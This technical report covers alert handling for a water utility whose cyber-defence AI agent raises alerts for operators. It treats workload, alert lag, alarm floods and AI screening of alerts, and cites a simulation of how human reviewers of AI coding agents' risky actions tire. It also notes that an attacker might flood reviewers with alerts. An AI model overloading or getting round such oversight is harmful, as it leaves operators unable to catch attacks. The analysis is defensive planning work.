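All four rows pass the alarm standard. Within a six-hour budget, one operator can't investigate all the unscreened alerts at either speed, and can handle the alerts from Amazon's agent only if each investigation takes about five minutes. The operator can easily handle the alerts from the language model without fixed rules, but that model dismisses too many real attacks, so a manageable workload isn't enough to recommend a system.

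Halving the time per alert reduces the operator's load as much as halving the number of alerts, without discarding any true ones. Putting the gauge reading and the contractor's number next to each alert could save the operator several minutes.

An operator needs some time free of alerts, because they arrive unevenly and a queue can form well before the average workload reaches 100%. True alerts will probably also take much longer to handle than false ones. If each of the 1.8 real attacks a day took the operator two hours, they would use 3.6 of the six hours and leave time for only 14 false alerts at ten minutes each.

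A defence agent's alerts may not involve the kind of work that the alarm standard's count is based on, so the count doesn't transfer to the agent. Planners can still use the workload calculation, which requires only the number of alerts, the time each one takes and the time available.

### When more review makes a system less safe

Asking the operator to review everything, as a cautious manager might, could backfire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) uses a simulation to explore this risk for AI agents that write and run code. In the study, software scores the risk of each proposed action and either allows it or sends it to a person for approval.

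Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, choosing many that were hard to judge, and used fixed rules and a language model to score them. Turan simulated the human reviewer with a formula. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first *C* reviews, where *C* is their capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

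Turan then varied the share of actions that went to the reviewer. Sending too few let the software approve dangerous actions, and sending too many wore the reviewer out. The safest share was in between:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
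| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation involved no real reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. The simulation therefore shows that more review can reduce safety if people tire in this way, but it doesn't test whether they do. The percentages are even less transferable to the utility, because Turan labelled about two-thirds of the test actions as dangerous, whereas fewer than 1% of the utility's alerts are true.

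The curve can still illustrate how the number of alerts affects the number of attacks caught. Suppose the utility's operators work 12-hour shifts, with about 101 alerts in each, and tire like Turan's reviewer with a capacity of 25. If they reviewed every alert, they would catch about 55% of the attacks among them. Since the agent misses 10% of attacks, they would catch about half of all attacks. If AIDA screened the alerts with its published error rates, only 87% of attacks would reach the operators, but they would have only about two alerts to review each shift and would catch every attack among them. Screening could therefore increase the number of attacks that people catch, even if it discards a few true alerts.

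Real operators probably wouldn't tire in this way. Turan's simulated reviewer never recovers, even after a quiet hour, and a ten-second approval is as tiring as a ten-minute investigation. It also becomes equally careless about everything, whereas the professionals in Louisiana protected their handling of the more important alarms by hurrying the rest. If the utility's operators did the same, correct priorities would limit the damage from overload, but an attack the utility had ranked low would get the least attention on the busiest shifts.

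## Allowing for alerts that arrive late

An operator with a manageable load can still get an alert too late to use it. The utility's agent takes 12 minutes to deliver an alert, and the operator then needs time to check it and act. Before setting an alarm's limit, designers calculate how much warning the operator needs. The same calculation works for a defence agent, but the utility has fewer options when the warning is too short. It can lower the limit on a tank's level to get an earlier warning, but it has no similar measurement for an intruder.

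### Working backwards from the harm

To set an alarm limit, the designer works back from the moment of harm, subtracting the time needed for each step that prevents it. Suppose the water in the utility's tank rises by half a percentage point a minute. The inlet valve takes 3 minutes to close, the operator needs 7 minutes to find the cause and give the command, and the designer adds a margin of 5 minutes. In those 15 minutes the level rises 7.5 points, so the alarm has to sound at 92.5% or lower to prevent an overflow at 100%. A limit of 90% gives 20 minutes before the overflow. The time to respond is the longest the operator can take after the alarm and still prevent the harm. Here it is 17 minutes, because the valve needs the last 3 minutes to close.

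*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance written after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, describes a hypothetical petrol tank filling at 250 cubic metres an hour. The last alarm sounds 40 minutes before the tank would overflow, and the worst-case response takes 30 minutes, which leaves 10 to spare. To get that much warning, the depot normally has to leave about 167 cubic metres of the tank empty. If the alarm arrived 12 minutes late, the worst-case response would finish two minutes after the tank began to overflow.

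More time also makes a correct response more likely. The guidance quotes a handbook that assumes operators fail one time in 10 when they have 10 minutes, and one time in 100 when they have 40. These are planning assumptions, and the depot uses the one-in-100 figure only because the action is simple and needs no diagnosis, and because more than one competent person is in the control room. An alert about a contractor's account does need diagnosis, so the utility shouldn't assume one failure in 100 even with 40 minutes. The 2009 final version of *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* similarly says that any credit for recovering from human error should depend on how well the warning helps with diagnosis and how much time remains.

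### Why fewer false alarms often mean more delay

Waiting to see whether a warning sign persists is an easy way to avoid false alarms, but it also delays real alarms. In *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, Adnan, Izadi and Chen (2011) calculated this delay for the two standard fixes, deadbands and delay timers.

A deadband delays the first warning only if engineers raise the alarm limit to accommodate it, according to the paper's formula. A delay timer postpones the first warning because the alarm sounds only after several consecutive readings have crossed the limit.

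If each reading from a healthy tank has an independent 10% chance of being wrongly over the limit, an alarm without a timer sounds falsely every 10 readings on average. A timer can delay the alarm until three readings in a row are over the limit. Getting two in a row takes an average of 10 readings to reach the first, plus one more. Nine times out of ten, that extra reading is within the limit and the count starts again, so the average wait is (10 + 1) / 0.1, or 110 readings. For three in a row, it is (110 + 1) / 0.1, or 1,110 readings.

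Suppose each reading has a 90% chance of being over the limit when the tank really is too full. The same arithmetic gives an average detection time of 1.1 readings without the timer and 3.7 with it. At one reading a minute, the timer reduces false alarms from one every 10 minutes to one every 18.5 hours, and delays a real alarm by about 2.6 minutes. This 111-fold cut in false alarms is also the cut needed for half of the alerts from the utility's agent to be true.

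Adnan and colleagues chose limits that made the false-alarm and missed-alarm rates equal, then lengthened the timer. Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, did the same with flow readings taken once a second at an oil-sands plant. In both studies, an alarm on the first faulty reading has zero delay, so their delay figures are about one reading lower than mine.

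| Readings in a row | Error rate, simulated data | Average delay | Error rate, plant data | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 0.2 readings | Not given | Not given |
| 2 | 14% | 1.3 readings | 3.19% | 1.3 seconds |
| 3 | 6% | 2.9 readings | 0.64% | 2.8 seconds |
| 4 | 2.6% | 5.0 readings | 0.11% | 4.4 seconds |
| 5 | 1.0% | 7.7 readings | 0.02% | 6.4 seconds |

On the plant data, five seconds of extra delay nearly eliminated the errors. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites a similar result from an intensive care unit, where a 14-second delay halved false-positive alarms and a 19-second delay cut them by two-thirds.

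The trade-off can be much worse for a fault that the engineer didn't tune for. In Adnan's study of a pressure reading taken once a minute, a three-reading timer and limit suited to a strong fault detected that fault in about 2 minutes, but took 17 minutes on average to detect a weaker one. An intruder who works quietly could cause the same kind of delay on purpose. Adnan's looser version of the timer, such as one that needs any three of the last five readings to pass the limit, responds faster but lets through more false alarms.

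The order of work can hide this lost time. ISA's technical report (2024) places the choice of deadbands and delays in basic alarm design, after rationalisation has fixed the alarm limit. A delay added at that stage uses up time that the review team has already allotted to the operator, so somebody needs to recalculate how much time the operator has left.

Network detectors face the same trade-off. In *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016), raising the detection threshold reduces false positives but lengthens the time to detect an attack. Checking less often has a similar effect. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) gives the example of a detector that decides every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, so a 1% false-positive rate produces about 29 false alarms a day. If it decided every five minutes, the same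 rate would produce about three, but an attack that began just after one decision could not be detected until the next, almost five minutes later.

Engineers can also put a delay timer on a machine-learning model. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) describes a system that raises an alarm only after the predicted probability of a bad outcome has stayed above a threshold for several events in a row. I doubt that this would help the utility much. The calculation above assumes that errors are independent, but an authorised contractor with an unfamiliar laptop will look just as suspicious on the third event as on the first. A harmful command may also be a single event, with no later ones to wait for. A timer is much better suited to noisy counts, such as failed logins per minute, than to a changed controller program.

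### Where the agent's 12 minutes go

An agent's lag can come mostly from waiting for data, with little of it spent on analysis. The utility's 12 minutes might break down like this:

| Stage | Average | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log collection, with an upload every 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 0 to 10 |
| Waiting for later events that might explain the first | 5 minutes | 5 |
| The agent's own investigation | 1 minute | 1 |
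| Delivery to the operator's screen | 1 minute | 1 |
| Total | 12 minutes | 7 to 17 |

The split is invented, but research on agents supports its general pattern. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) gave language models the logs from 25 minutes before an alert to 5 minutes after it. Those logs were already recorded, but a live agent would have to wait five minutes after the alert to get the same evidence.

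The investigation itself was quick. The two models that Eilertsen and colleagues ran on their own hardware completed 100 investigations in under an hour, or less than 36 seconds each on average. The AIDA system from Tsegai and colleagues averaged 12.7 seconds per alert. It made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, so the extra searching was mainly on alerts that no person would see. A faster model would therefore save the utility only seconds per alert, while uploading logs every minute would save about four and a half minutes on average.

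The choice of model can still make the lag less predictable. Eilertsen and colleagues let each model request one further round of investigation. GPT-5-mini requested it in 98 of 100 runs on harmless logs and in none of the runs on an attack, whereas Gemma 3 requested it in about a third of both. The study used small models and a single attack scenario, so these percentages won't apply to other systems. But a model update could change how long alerts take without changing their accuracy, so the utility should measure the new version's speed as well as its accuracy.

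### How the utility would spend 40 minutes

Suppose an intruder logs in through a contractor's account and needs 40 minutes to reach a pump controller. The operator can stop the intruder by cutting remote access. Investigating the alert takes 10 minutes. Telling the SOC, putting the pumps under local control and disconnecting the link takes another 8.

| Minutes after the login | What happens | Time used |
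| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 12 | The alert travels to the operator | 12 |
| 12 to 22 | The alert can wait in the queue | 10 |
| 22 to 32 | The operator investigates | 10 |
| 32 to 40 | The operator acts | 8 |

The operator has 28 minutes to respond, and the work takes 18, which leaves 10 spare. Bad luck with the log upload uses up 5 of those. If the alert goes to the SOC first, an analyst's phone call takes a few more. An operator who has just opened another alert will be busy for all 10. The petrol depot also had 10 minutes left over, but that was after a worst-case response. The utility's budget uses average times, with no margin added.

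The number of alerts affects how often waiting in the queue would by itself use up the 10 minutes. The next table assumes that alerts arrive at random, that each takes exactly 10 minutes to investigate, and that the operator handles them in order and can drop any other work immediately.

| Alerts a day | Share of the operator's time | Alerts that wait more than 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36 | 25% | 4% |
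| 72 | 50% | 18% |
| 108 | 75% | 47% |
| 202 | More than 100% | Nearly all, as the queue keeps growing |

An operator who is busy with alerts only half the time would therefore open about one in six of them too late. The real share would be higher, because operators can't always stop their other work right away.

Sending alerts sooner doesn't necessarily reduce the share that miss the deadline. If the agent stopped waiting five minutes for later events, its lag would fall to 7 minutes, and an alert could queue for 15 minutes and still meet the deadline. At 36 alerts a day, the share that missed it would fall from 4% to about 1.5%. But if having less evidence led the agent to send twice as many alerts, or 72 a day, about 10% would miss it.

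The 40 minutes is the least certain number in the budget. An engineer can calculate how fast a tank fills, but an intruder might need ten minutes or a month. Incident responders publish "breakout times" (from an intruder's first access to the first move to another machine) and "dwell times" (from first access to discovery), but neither measures how long an intruder takes to reach a particular pump. The utility could get a more relevant figure by having testers attack a copy of its own network, and it should plan around the fastest of them. With 12 minutes of lag and 18 of work, any attack that takes less than 30 minutes will finish before the operator does, even when the queue is empty, so stopping it would need some automatic response.

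### Predictable and variable lag

An average lag of 12 minutes can include some very late alerts. Nine alerts in ten might take 5 minutes and the tenth 75, perhaps because a remote pumping station lost its connection. The average is the same as if every alert took 12 minutes, but one alert in ten arrives after the 40 minutes have passed. The utility should base its budget on a slow alert, such as the slowest in 20, and report that figure next to the average.

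A steady lag is also easier to work with. If alerts always arrive 12 minutes late, the operator knows when the login happened and can check the pump's speed from then on. If the lag varies, the operator can do this only if the alert gives the time of the event as well as the time it arrived. Otherwise, the operator could mistake a normal reading from before the intrusion for evidence that the alert is false.

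### Late alerts that still allow containment

Missing the first deadline doesn't make an alert useless. In the earlier example, a tank overflows 40 minutes after somebody tampers with its pump controller. If this intruder changes the program on reaching the controller, the overflow comes 80 minutes after the login. The operator still needs 18 minutes to investigate and act:

| Operator opens the alert | What the operator can still do |
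| --- | --- |
| By minute 22 | Cut remote access before the intruder reaches the controller |
| Minutes 22 to 62 | Switch the pump to manual before the tank overflows |
| Minutes 62 to 80 | Limit the overflow, or prevent it if the work goes faster than planned |
| After minute 80 | Stop the flow, then help to repair the damage and trace the intruder |

The right action changes over time. At minute 50, an alert that still carries the instruction to cut remote access is dangerous, because the altered program will keep running after the intruder has gone. Each alert therefore needs an expiry time and a second instruction to replace the first. Ordinary software can work out both from the time of the event and the equipment table that the utility drew up when it chose its alerts.

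Once the damage is done and the plant is stable, the operator has nothing urgent to do about the alert, so under the rule used in rationalisation it goes to the SOC. But the analysts should treat it as live, because the intruder may still be connected and may be targeting other controllers.

### What late warnings do to trust

The most relevant experiments on late warnings come from driving simulators. In *The effect of alarm timing on driver behaviour* (2004), Abe and Richardson compared early, middle and late alarms from a system that warns of a collision ahead. Drivers responded soonest to the early alarms and trusted the late ones least. In a thesis on related experiments, Abe (2005) found that a late alarm could even delay braking.

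In *Alarm timing, trust and driver expectation for forward collision warning systems*, Abe and Richardson (2005) looked at what drivers count as late. The experiment used three speeds between 40 and 70 miles an hour and two following distances. Drivers judged an alarm late if they had already started to brake, and their trust then fell substantially. The alarm's promptness affected trust more than the improvement in braking did. A plant operator might react the same way to an alert about a pump that is already visibly malfunctioning, even if the alert explains why.

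A later simulator study by Abe and Richardson (2006) comes closest to the utility's problem. It exposed drivers to false and missing alarms and varied the alarms' timing. Drivers used to late alarms were reluctant to respond to a false one, and a missing alarm didn't affect them. Drivers used to early alarms tended to respond to the false alarm, and reacted late when an expected alarm didn't come. Late warnings thus seem to make people depend less on a system, both when it warns them and when it doesn't. This could protect them from its mistakes but also lead them to ignore its good warnings.

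False alarms have some of the same effects by themselves. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2002), in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, found that they lowered trust and slowed braking. This makes it hard for designers to fix late warnings by issuing them earlier, because earlier warnings are more often unnecessary. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, proposes a cautious early alert followed by a more serious late one. The utility could do something similar by reporting the suspicious login to the SOC at once and alerting the operator only when the account approaches a controller.

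These results apply to the utility only in a general way. A driver has seconds to react, can see the car ahead and finds out immediately whether the alarm was late, while an operator has minutes, can't see the intruder and may never learn when the attack began. The experiments make it likely that operators will trust late alerts less, but they don't show how much a 12-minute lag would reduce that trust. None of them combines a lag of minutes with alerts that are nearly always false, so any estimate of the joint effect is a guess.

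In the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, the signaller had very little time to respond to alarms of a kind that rarely mattered. A commuter train passed a red signal and hit a high-speed train, killing 31 people. The first alarm reached the signaller 21 seconds before the collision, and he took 18 seconds to respond. The public inquiry criticised the delay but accepted that a faster response could not have prevented the crash.

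Stanton and Baber (2008), in *Modelling of human alarm handling response times*, examined whether the signaller's 18-second response was slow. They collected 13 studies of alarm handling, most of them from aviation and process control, and added up the shortest and longest times for each stage of a response, which gave totals of 17 and 90 seconds. In the fastest case, noticing and acknowledging the alarm took 2 seconds, while investigating and correcting the problem took 13. A separate model of the signaller's tasks gave 19 seconds. They concluded that his response was commendable.

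About 1% of a signaller's alarms typically require action, almost the same share as at the utility. The signaller told the inquiry that in every earlier case he had dealt with, the train had stopped within the safe distance beyond the signal, and that he watched the screen expecting this one to stop too. Stanton and Baber think he probably changed his mind when a second alarm came seven seconds after the first.

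In effect, he may have applied his own delay timer. That habit was sensible for alarms with that record, and operators at the utility could easily develop it too. But an operator who waits for a second alert also has to wait through its lag. If the intruder's next suspicious act comes five minutes after the login, the agent will report it at minute 17, and half of the 10 spare minutes will be gone before the operator has checked anything.

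## Preparing for a flood of alerts

The utility's 40-minute budget allows for one alert to wait while the operator investigates another, but not for ten to arrive together. Alarm engineers call such a burst an alarm flood and plan for it separately, because average alarm rates don't show it. ProcessOnline's *Alarming discoveries* describes a petrochemical plant that averaged less than one alarm in ten minutes over half a year. Floods of about 20 alarms in ten minutes still occurred quite regularly, and some floods exceeded 100 alarms.

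### When a flood starts and ends

Under ISA-18.2, a flood starts when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The gap between the two numbers works like a deadband, so one long upset doesn't count as several short floods. The standard's target is for floods to take up less than 1% of the time, or about seven hours in a 30-day month. EEMUA 191 has separate bands for the ten minutes after a major upset:

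| New alarms in the ten minutes | EEMUA's judgement |
| --- | --- |
| More than 100 | Definitely excessive, and the operator will very likely abandon the alarm system |
| 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| Under 10 | Should be manageable, unless several alarms need a complex response |

Even ten alarms in ten minutes is a lot. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, operators can possibly keep up with that rate for short periods, but only if the alarms are simple.

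The safety consultancy exida defines a flood as more alarms than the operator can effectively manage, and gives ten in ten minutes only as an example. By that definition, three simultaneous alerts are already a flood for the utility's operator. Each investigation takes 10 minutes, and an alert can wait 10 minutes before it becomes too late to stop the intruder. If three alerts arrive together, the operator starts the first at once and the second just in time, but the third waits 20 minutes, which is too long.

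If the agent's 202 daily alerts arrived independently, ten or more would fall within the same ten minutes, which counts as a flood under the ISA definition, about once in eight years. The alerts in a flood therefore almost certainly have a common cause, and looking for it is likely to be quicker than investigating them one at a time.

### The Milford Haven explosion

The best-known alarm flood preceded the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven. On the morning of 24 July, an electrical storm disturbed several parts of the refinery, and lightning started a fire in the unit that distils crude oil. Operators then spent hours trying to stabilise the cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. HSE published its investigation of the explosion in 1997.

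In that unit, liquid kept flowing into a vessel called the debutaniser while its outlet valve was stuck shut. The control system showed the valve as open. The vessel filled, and liquid escaped through the pressure-relief system into the flare drum, which is meant to catch liquid before waste gas is burned at the flare. The drum overfilled too, and liquid entered a corroded outlet pipe that was not designed to carry it. The pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded at 1.23 pm, injuring 26 people.

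In the last 11 minutes, the control system presented two operators with 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. The alarm priorities gave them little help, because 87% of the system's 2,040 alarms were high priority (the usual target is about 5%). The operators missed the warning of a high level in the flare drum. They also had no overview display to show them that more liquid was entering the debutaniser than leaving it, so they treated the symptoms of the upset without finding the cause.

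HSE recommended limiting alarms to a number that operators can monitor and making safety-critical ones easy to distinguish. It also recommended overview displays that compare what enters and leaves a process, training for long, stressful upsets, and final plant protection that does not depend on an operator responding to an alarm. Better alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion, because the stuck valve, the corroded pipe and an earlier change to the drum's pumping system all contributed. The refinery lost all production for two months and part of it for two more, according to Campbell Brown (1997) in *Synopsis*, a digest of a British engineering meeting on alarm floods.

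A flood can also undermine a site's safety calculations. Some plants count an operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection. According to *Examination of Events That Occur during an Alarm Flood*, counting it may no longer be valid in a flood, because the critical alarm can scroll off the screen before anyone sees it. The utility's 40-minute budget has the same weakness.

### How plants thin out a flood

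Suppose the utility's main pump stops. The control system may then raise alarms for low flow in the pipe, low pressure at several sites and a falling tank level. Every alarm is correct, but most only indicate effects of the pump stopping.

Suppression by plant state hides alarms that aren't useful in the plant's current condition. For example, when a pump's status changes to "stopped", a rule hides its low-flow alarm until the pump restarts. Results vary widely. Campbell Brown reports a software supplier's example in which suppression cut the alarms from a fired heater's shutdown from 176 to 14 over 45 minutes. In a trial of the same supplier's software at BP's Grangemouth refinery, suppression cut alarms by only 18% in one shutdown and 23.5% in another. Cuts of that size would have left more than 200 of Milford Haven's 275 alarms.

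Grouping replaces several alarms that have one cause with a single alarm. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has four duplicate sets of reactor protection equipment, and its engineers found that they could group 696 alarms from this equipment into 233. Sizewell's operators didn't much like grouping, but together with shelving and suppression by plant state, it reduced the alarms that needed their attention from an estimated 6,500 a day to about 730.

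A first-out display shows which alarm in a group came first. If the alarm for a stopped pump came before the one for low pressure, the order suggests that the pump caused the pressure drop. But the first alarm isn't always for the original fault, since a slow sensor may report that fault after a fast one has reported its effects.

Shelving hides one troublesome alarm for a limited time. Operators usually do this by hand, but Drax power station in England automated it for repeating alarms. An alarm that sounded more than ten times in five minutes disappeared from the active list for 20 minutes. If it started repeating again during a 20-minute trial period, the system doubled the shelving time, up to 640 minutes (nearly 11 hours). An operator could therefore work most of a shift without the alarm, though a change of colour on the list showed that it was shelved.

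### Whether fewer alarms lead to better decisions

Engineers often judge these remedies by how many alarms they remove. According to Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?*, the use of alarm management during upsets has been based more on faith than on proven results. Experiments on operators' performance provide only modest evidence that it helps.

The most realistic of them appears in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), a report for the US nuclear regulator. Six two-person crews from a Finnish nuclear power station each ran eight simple and eight complex scenarios in a full control-room simulator. The researchers compared the full set of alarms with two reduced sets, one without nuisance alarms (about 50% fewer alarms) and one without nuisance or redundant alarms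 (about 75% fewer).

The alarm reductions made little difference to performance. Every crew detected the disturbances and dealt with them effectively, and the reductions had no significant effect on an overall measure of the plant's condition. Still, all 12 operators ranked the full set of alarms last, and 10 ranked the largest reduction first. Several said they mainly noticed the reduction once the disturbance was over.

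With only six crews, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers attribute the result to the crews having plenty of other information and changing how they worked when there were too many alarms. One operator stopped using the alarm system as soon as he recognised the disturbance and followed the process displays instead. The utility's operator has no such display for network sessions, so the number of alerts may matter more at the utility.

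Earlier studies of alarm reduction had mixed results. In the review that introduces their experiment, Stanton and colleagues argue that alarm reduction has been disappointing because it deprives operators of information. Brookhaven National Laboratory reviewed a wider set of studies and found some benefits. The table combines the two reviews.

| Year and participants | Change to the alarms | Result |
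| --- | --- | --- |
| 1982, students with static displays | Filtered list | More accurate diagnosis of some faults, but no faster |
| 1985, seven two-person crews | About 50% fewer | Little effect |
| 1988, three operators | Filtered list | No improvement, though the operators liked it |
| 1988–89, nine three-person crews | Fewer high-priority alarms | Second fault found sooner in three of four scenarios |
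| 1989, participants not described | 80% fewer, with colour coding | More control actions and a longer time to regain control |
| 1992, 15 licensed operators | Usual shutdown alarms hidden | Half as many unusual alarms missed |

Several of these studies changed the display along with the number of alarms, so they can't separate the two effects. Stanton and colleagues treat the extra control actions in the 1989 study as a sign of higher workload, while the original researchers suggested that operators might have been diagnosing and controlling the plant more effectively.

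The clearest benefits came when operators had to find something unusual among alarms they already expected. Operators in the 1992 tests missed fewer alarms that didn't belong to a normal shutdown, and the nine crews usually found a second fault sooner. The utility would face a similar problem if a real attack happened during a harmless flood of alerts. But the evidence conflicts even here. In the 1985 study, crews detected 81% of events that occurred early in a scenario and 51% of those that occurred late, and filtering did little to help.

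### What operators lose when alarms disappear

A redundant alarm can still confirm what the operator thinks is happening. After a reactor shuts down, many alarms appear in a familiar pattern, and operators use them to check that valves have closed and pumps have stopped. One of the Finnish operators said this check becomes difficult when those alarms are missing. Similarly, an operator in the 1992 tests objected to suppression because the timing of routine alarms helps a crew understand an upset.

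A missing alarm can be informative too. If the utility's main pump stops, a low-flow alarm should follow. If it doesn't, either water is reaching the pipe from somewhere else or the flow reading is wrong. A rule that always hides the low-flow alarm after a pump stops would remove this clue, unless the software also reports when the alarm isn't triggered.

Hiding alarms on a second screen avoids some of the loss. Ten of the 12 Finnish operators preferred this to a permanent display of low-priority alarms, which they thought could distract them, but they didn't want the alarms deleted. A less drastic option, described in guidance from EPRI, the research institute of the US electric power industry, is for software to highlight the unusual alarms after a shutdown and leave all the others in place. Engineers can learn which alarms are usual from the plant's history and a simulator.

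### Displays and habits for a flood

Control rooms commonly show alarms as a scrolling list or as tiles, which are labelled boxes in fixed positions that light up. The Finnish operators liked lists when there were few alarms, because a list gives the time and sequence. When there were many, they abandoned the lists and were reluctant to scroll to hidden pages. Eight of the 12 preferred a small set of tiles for key alarms, plus a list for detail. In a 1984 experiment that Brookhaven National Laboratory reviewed, 24 chemical-plant trainees also performed worse with a sequential list than with fixed positions, and the difference grew as alarms became more frequent.

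How operators work through a display also matters. *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries through alarm summary display* (Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of 24 certified operators in a simulated plant. It compared a traditional list with a new display that showed alarms on a timeline with icons and short descriptions. Operators who used the new display with a formal strategy, looking at one equipment area at a time, responded to more events and made fewer false responses than when they used the list. The improvement came from the display and the strategy together, so a utility that bought the display without training its operators in the strategy might not get it. *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*, in Chemical Processing, describes a trial which also found that a display's effectiveness could depend on the operator's strategy. One ineffective strategy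 was to acknowledge alarms one at a time without narrowing the list to an equipment area.

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent experiment in Turin that included AI advice. The researchers divided 92 people, mostly master's students, into four equal groups. Each person dealt with three emergencies in a simulated formaldehyde plant, whose 80 alarms were set up to imitate nuisance alarms and floods. The first group had unprioritised alarms and paper procedures, and the second had the same procedures with prioritised alarms. The third had procedures on screen, and the fourth also had an AI system that suggested actions.

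*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (2024) reports that the group without alarm priorities took longer to respond, opened more screens than necessary and chose alarms by trial and error. In the third emergency, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the other alarms. The participants had only an hour's training, so experienced operators might do better, but the utility shouldn't assume that telling staff by phone to ignore the rest will work. Hiding the other alerts for a few minutes would probably be more reliable.

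Some participants didn't notice the AI advice immediately, and some skipped important steps while using it. When the advice seemed to conflict with the written procedures, participants stopped using the AI. Others turned to it only when they had too little time to follow the procedures, which is the situation a flood of alerts creates. An AI summary for the utility's operator should therefore refer to the written procedure the operator already knows.

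### Why an agent's alerts can flood

An alarm flood in an industrial plant usually follows one physical disturbance. For example, when a pump stops, the flow drops in the pipe it feeds. Engineers can trace these effects on a drawing and write alarm suppression rules years in advance. An AI agent's alerts may have no such physical connection, and very different causes can produce the same sudden backlog of alerts.

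| Cause | Likely pattern | First check | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real attack | Different suspicious actions that share an account or a machine | Independent gauges, and a SOC trace of the account | Treat the alerts as one incident |
| Software rollout | The same change on many machines | Call the person running the rollout | Group the expected changes until the rollout ends |
| Faulty model update | Unrelated equipment, starting when the new model does | Run the old model on the same sessions | Restore the old model and re-examine the sessions |

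An opponent might also try to overload the reviewers, so the utility should never treat a flood of alerts as evidence that nothing serious is happening.

A single real attack can produce many alerts, as happened with the compromised server at Yang and colleagues' supercomputing centre. Investigating each alert separately would waste hours on one intrusion.

A rollout can cause just as large a flood. If the utility installs new remote-access software on 300 computers in an hour, and the agent sends one alert for each, the operator receives 50 alerts every ten minutes. Investigating them all at ten minutes each would take 50 hours. But the utility can't discard them all. The agent usually sends 1.8 true alerts a day, so there is about a 7% chance that one arrives during that hour.

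A faulty model update may cause a flood that doesn't end on its own. Suppose a new version flags 2% of harmless sessions instead of 0.1%. The agent would then send about 4,000 false alerts a day, or 28 every ten minutes, and the rate wouldn't fall below five per ten minutes until somebody restored the old version. If that took one night shift, the flood would use up the utility's 1% allowance for the month. Afterwards, the utility could run the old model on the stored sessions and send the resulting alerts to the SOC.

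### Which remedies carry over

The industrial practice of grouping alarms also works well for alerts from cyber-defence agents, provided that they are grouped by facts such as the machine, the account and the time. A group should have the highest priority of any alert in it and should alert the operator again when it gains a new machine or a different kind of action. Otherwise, an operator who has read "software rollout, 300 computers" might miss that the 301st alert concerns a pump controller's program.

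Suppressing alerts by state is riskier for an agent than for a pump, because a stopped pump necessarily causes low flow, while a rollout only makes certain alerts likely. The rollout schedule can serve as the "state", but the suppression rule should cover only the named computers, the expected change and the planned hours. The operator's screen should show when the rule is active. The Finnish operators worried that someone might misread the plant after a colleague changed the level of alarm processing, and the same confusion could arise at a shift change.

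Operators could also shelve a type of alert by hand, recording the reason and setting a short time limit. Drax's automatic shelving is a poor fit because a chattering alarm repeats one measurement, whereas repeated alerts about a controller may refer to separate acts.

First-out displays need more care because the agent's lag varies, so the first alert to arrive may not describe the first event. Software should sort alerts by when the events happened. Even then, the earliest alert may not mark the start of the attack, since the agent may have missed earlier events.

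Displays and working habits need the least adaptation. The utility could give each pumping station and treatment area a fixed tile on the display, with the agent's alerts and the process alarms side by side. An operator who works through one area at a time would see a suspicious program change next to a falling tank level. This would help the operator distinguish an attack that is affecting the water supply from a rollout that affects only computers.

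The utility should also decide in advance what happens when a flood starts. A third waiting alert could automatically call a second person, since by then one operator can't meet the deadlines. If most of the alerts concern outside connections, the operator could put the pumps under local control and cut remote access once, before investigating individual alerts. In line with HSE's recommendation about final protection, an overflow switch that doesn't depend on the network would protect the tank even if the operator never reached the right alert.

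### Using a second AI to sort the flood

During a flood, a second AI could read the alerts much faster than a person and either group them or hide those it judges harmless. At AIDA's average of 12.7 seconds per alert, one copy could screen the rollout's 300 alerts in just over an hour, and several copies could do so in minutes. If AIDA kept its published error rates, it would cut the faulty update's 4,000 daily false alerts to about 46. Investigating those would still take nearly eight hours, more than the operator's six-hour budget.

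The published rates may not hold in a flood, because a faulty update produces unfamiliar false alerts and a rollout changes what normal activity looks like. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing a filter on alerts from a later period than those it learned from, and reporting how its performance declines over time. They also recommend measuring how much it shrinks the queue at a fixed rate of missed attacks. For grouping alerts, they suggest comparing a method with a simpler one. If grouping by machine and hour works nearly as well as using a language model, the utility should choose the simpler rule, since its operators can understand it.

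The larger danger is that a single error hides several alerts. Suppose an intrusion produces three alerts and the second AI wrongly hides 3.1% of true alerts, as AIDA did. If its mistakes were independent, it would hide all three in about one in 34,000 intrusions. But all three alerts may depend on the same misleading record, such as a maintenance booking for the wrong day. If that record leads the AI to dismiss them all, it could hide every alert in as many as one in 32 intrusions.

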